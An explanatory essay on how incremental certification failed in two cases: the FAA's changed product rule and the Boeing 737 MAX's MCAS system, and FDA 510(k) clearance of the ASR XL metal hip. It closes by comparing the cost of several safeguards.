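Two American regulatory regimes, one for modified aircraft and one for medical devices, have for decades approved products by examining how they differ from earlier ones. Both have approved products that harmed people. In the aircraft case, the dangerous change was to software that did what its requirements specified. The best-known device case involves a metal hip rather than software, but both cases are useful tests of incremental certification because the mistakes lay in deciding what to examine.

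### The rule for changed aircraft

A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft can usually amend the existing type certificate instead of applying for a new one. Safety rules become stricter over the years, and Section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, known as the changed product rule, determines which edition the modified aircraft must meet. The current text, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the rules in force on the day of the application. An applicant may use older rules where the change is not significant, where an area is unaffected, or where meeting the current rules would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions used for the original certification no longer hold.

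A new certificate is necessary only when a change is so extensive that almost everything needs investigating again. Until the early 1940s, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), even an alternative engine required one. Regulators then loosened the rules, and in the early 1950s an applicant converted a popular single-engine aircraft into a twin under an amended certificate. In response, regulators required a new certificate for any change in the number of engines. By 1997 the FAA was worried about gradual change, in which each model differed little from the last but the series ended in a substantially different aircraft. It therefore adopted a rule in 2000 that requires each change to be considered together with earlier ones.

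How far an applicant must look for effects is less clear. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency had replaced the words "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change" because it never meant applicants to certify the whole product again. But the team that later reviewed the 737 MAX read the rule as starting from the whole aircraft and presuming every part affected until the applicant shows otherwise. The two readings lead to different results only if the applicant overlooks an effect, in which case the affected part would still be examined under the second reading but not under the first.

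### How a new function changed an old sensor

The Boeing 737 received its original certificate in 1967. Boeing applied to certify the MAX version in 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected an automatic function called MCAS had pushed the planes' noses down because of a single faulty sensor.

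MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX might otherwise have failed the handling rules for tight, high-speed turns. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined how the FAA had certified that system. The reviewers came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. One of their main findings concerns the angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The changed product rule required no new assessment of these sensors, because Boeing had not altered them since the previous 737 and no change to the aircraft affected them. But MCAS relied on them, so a false reading could now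 move the stabilizer.

The rule directs attention to what a change affects, but here the danger came from a sensor that affected the change. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change". An evidence graph would have had the same gap, because the sensor did not rely on MCAS. A tool could have flagged the danger only if someone had recorded that the claim "a false reading is tolerable" depended on which functions used the sensor.

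Boeing also relied on an old assumption that a crew would recognise a wrong MCAS movement within one second and react within three more. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily counter, but it would move twice as far if the crew took eight seconds.

The reviewers found no studies supporting the four-second figure. It came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. Research with airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events they expected. A false sensor reading would also set off other warnings, which could distract the crew from the moving stabilizer. Boeing had reused its assumptions from earlier models about how crews respond to false readings, without formally checking whether they still held with MCAS.

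### The expansion that escaped reassessment

Boeing's analysis of combined failures used Revision C of the requirements for MCAS, which covered only high speeds, like the version already on a military tanker. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment. It also concluded that repeated wrong activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position after each one.

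Another weakness of the analysis was that Boeing considered only the worst combination of angle-of-attack sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated this combination as catastrophic, and adding MCAS could not make the rating any worse, so it did not update the analysis. But MCAS had made false readings from one sensor alone more dangerous, and that failure was much more likely.

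As a hypothetical example, suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and two sensors fail independently in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If only the double failure can destroy the aircraft, the risk meets the one-in-a-billion target. If a new function lets a single failure destroy it too, the risk rises 100,000-fold, even though the worst outcome is still the loss of the aircraft.

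Boeing's calculation for wrong activation also relied on the aircraft rarely being in certain flight conditions. Boeing rated the failure as hazardous, which allows a probability of 10⁻⁷. It multiplied the system's failure probability by 10⁻³ for the flight conditions, so the system itself had to meet only 10⁻⁴. The reviewers said that this was not standard practice and that the 10⁻³ came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests. Such a factor also has to be rechecked whenever a function starts working in new conditions.

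### Which faults belong to the method

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the process worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, system integration, or human factors. Boeing showed compliance one change at a time and mostly analysed failures at the subsystem level. The reviewers wanted every change evaluated for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew, with mandatory reviews at that level. The depth of the assessment would depend on that effect, so a trivial change would not need a full investigation.

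The missing analysis of Revision D is a different kind of fault, because here Boeing failed to apply the method properly. Any incremental method requires an impact analysis when a function gains new powers. Regulators could not easily notice the omission because the description of MCAS was scattered over several documents and the certification plans did not mention its extension to low speeds. Boeing also removed information about MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

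FAA oversight was also thin. The FAA had authorised a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing to do certification work on its behalf. The FAA office supervising the unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to the Boeing unit. The reviewers saw signs of undue pressure on the unit's members. They believed direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS design, though they did not think delegation was unsafe in itself.

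These problems could have occurred on an entirely new aircraft. In 2020, a special committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation rejected the idea that certifying the MAX as a new type would necessarily have made it safer. The guidance behind the assumed four-second response also applied to new designs, which supports the committee's view. The FAA's *Response to Official Report of the Special Committee* (2022) nevertheless lists amended type certificates among the areas for improvement, along with system safety and delegation.

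The MAX's status as a derivative did affect its warnings. Boeing obtained exceptions from newer rules on alerting crews by arguing that differences from the previous 737 might confuse pilots. That reasoning applies only to pilots who had flown the older model. Some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

None of this means that amended designs have a bad safety record. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, noted that airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and many of those aircraft were derivatives. The FAA's 1997 proposal also gives a reason for allowing amended designs. In 1957 regulators made it easier to fit turboprop engines to existing airliners because the new engines were safer and more reliable. Requiring a new certificate each time would have discouraged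 such improvements.

### What the law of 2020 changed

Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which has sections on disclosing safety-critical information, limiting delegation, assessing system safety and alerting crews. Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more before the crashes. The FAA proposed detailed disclosure rules in the Federal Register (2024).

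The Act left the changed product rule in place, but Section 117 told the FAA to reconsider it with other authorities and to ask whether manufacturers should lose the right to amend a type certificate after a fixed time. The research organisation MITRE studied such a time limit and found "no clear safety benefit", according to Aviation Week's *FAA’s Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. MITRE preferred to identify the rules most critical to safety and make exceptions to them harder to get. FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), by a group of six authorities, reached similar conclusions. It also proposed a "reference type design", normally the version that received the original certificate. Authorities would measure accumulated change from it when deciding whether an aircraft needed a new certificate.

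A committee made up largely of manufacturers then worked out possible limits. Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) would require a new certificate for an airliner when at least three of five characteristics had changed enough:

- the main physical configuration, such as the position of the wings or engines
- the airframe, for example fuselage length by more than 40% or wing area by more than 30%
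- the systems that perform critical functions, if changes to them had accumulated extensively
- the principle of propulsion
- thrust or maximum weight, by more than 45%.

The committee applies the same thinking to the lesser category of significant changes. In its example, one model's maximum weight rises by 9% and a later model's by another 10%. The authority would treat the second increase as 19%, unless the manufacturer had brought the affected areas up to the latest rules in between.

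The committee drafted the limits but opposed using a separate reference design. It argued that a single fixed reference could make further development uneconomic and discourage manufacturers from updating their products. It asked for exceptions for safety improvements and special-purpose aircraft. It also asked that products already over the limits be allowed to grow another 10% in measures such as weight and wing area. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in these requests, but the same concern about safety improvements persuaded regulators in 1957.

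Limits like these would probably not have caught MCAS. MCAS alone could have met at most one of the five criteria, the one for systems. The existing test of whether certification assumptions still hold fits the case much better, but it works only if somebody has written the assumptions down and checks them. *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposes to define these assumptions by relating them to a product's key characteristics. That could make the test clearer, or too narrow if the characteristics leave out how pilots behave. The authorities had already warned that another of the committee's definitions might lead them to classify fewer changes as significant.

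The committee submitted the addendum in July 2026, and its proposals remain recommendations. In August 2026, more than five years after the Act, the changed product rule still applied only to a change and the areas it affects.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The FDA clears most of the medical devices it reviews through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The highest-risk devices normally need premarket approval instead, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

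A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. The chain can lead back to products sold before the law took effect in May 1976, and nobody had to prove that those were safe.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced such a chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy. They found 95 ancestor devices going back more than five decades, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial to get the ASR XL cleared. Its metal ball and cup could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after British registry data showed that surgeons had to replace about one in eight within five years.

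As with updates to Fibresolve, small losses can add up along a chain. Suppose 5% of patients with the original hip implant need it replaced within five years, and each new model raises that rate by one percentage point. After eight new models, the rate is 13%. A trial would need roughly 8,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one model and the next, but only about 200 in each group to compare the eighth model with the original. Comparing new models with the original therefore makes accumulated harm much easier to detect, if good data on the original exist.

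The ASR XL did not fail through such a steady decline. Its history shows a different weakness, which is that the manufacturer could use a device as a link in the chain even though surgeons had stopped using it.

### What recall counts can and cannot tell

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious because the devices could cause grave harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Another eight were exempt from review, and four were counterfeit or in other categories.

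Far more devices take the 510(k) route, so the 71% alone does not show that it is the more dangerous one. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) counted the FDA's decisions for fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Dividing each route's recalls by its decisions gives a rough comparison.

| Route | Most serious recalls, 2005–2009 | Clearances or approvals, 2003–2007 | Recalls per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 80 | about 12,160 | 0.7 |
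| Premarket approval, original applications only | 21 | about 170 | 12 |
| Premarket approval, including supplements for changes | 21 | about 835 | 2.5 |

The ranking is reversed, but these rates do not show that 510(k) makes devices safer. Devices that need premarket approval, such as implanted defibrillators, are more likely to kill someone when they fail. The periods also differ, and some recalled devices had reached the market before 2003. Some recalls result from manufacturing mistakes that neither review could have prevented. A fair comparison would need similar devices that went through different routes. Zuckerman and colleagues' figures do show that the FDA used 510(k) to clear many devices whose failure could be fatal.

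The Institute of Medicine raised a more basic objection in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It concluded that the 510(k) process generally does not evaluate whether a device is safe and effective, and cannot as long as its standard is equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended replacing the process, but did not conclude that the devices on the market were unsafe.

The FDA replied that it did not think 510(k) should be eliminated, though it was open to improving it. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' association, objected to replacing a working process with an unspecified one. Supporters also noted that well over 99% of cleared devices had never had the most serious kind of recall. That is a fair answer to the recall count but not to the Institute's objection, because the average can be low even when a few product families have serious defects. In 2016 the FDA required premarket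 approval for metal-on-metal total hips, which ended the use of 510(k) for that family but kept the general process.

### Three safeguards and what they cost

The first safeguard is to record the assumptions that unchanged parts rely on, including assumptions about people, and to check them at every change. The check has to cover both what the change affects and what it depends on. Boeing recorded many assumptions, but on sheets separate from the requirements, where engineers working on the requirements could not readily see them. The dependency records in a modular safety case would be a natural place for such assumptions.

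The second is a limit on accumulated change, measured from a fixed reference. It suits slow decline, as in the example of the eight hips, but can miss a small change with a large effect. It also gives manufacturers a reason to stop just below the limit, even when the next change would make the product safer.

The third is to reassess the whole system periodically, even when no single change seems to require it. For an implant, this could mean comparing registry results with those of the best older devices. For an aircraft, engineers would repeat the hazard analysis of the complete system, using service records to test the old assumptions. But a fixed timetable can be too slow. The first MAX crash came less than 20 months after certification, so a review every five years would have come too late. There should therefore be an extra review before release whenever software gains control of something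 new or starts operating in new conditions, both of which were true of MCAS.

By the earlier figures, the original evidence cost $10 million, a typical change costs $0.5 million, and a hazard analysis of the whole system costs $1 million. Suppose also that the firm makes ten changes a year, that checking the recorded assumptions takes 100 hours at $200 an hour, and that one change in ten triggers an extra review.

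| Safeguard | Added cost per change |
|---|---|
| Checking recorded assumptions | $20,000 |
| Full certification after every 20 changes | $500,000 |
| Whole-system review every five years | $20,000 |
| Extra review for one change in ten | $100,000 |

The limit on accumulated change is by far the most expensive measure and would double the cost of a typical change. The other measures together would add $140,000, or 28%, not counting the initial work of writing the assumptions down. A firm that adopted every measure would pay $1.14 million per change, about a ninth of the $10.3 million it would cost to redo everything each time. The extra review works only if someone recognises which changes need it. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new or novel, partly because the military tanker already had it.
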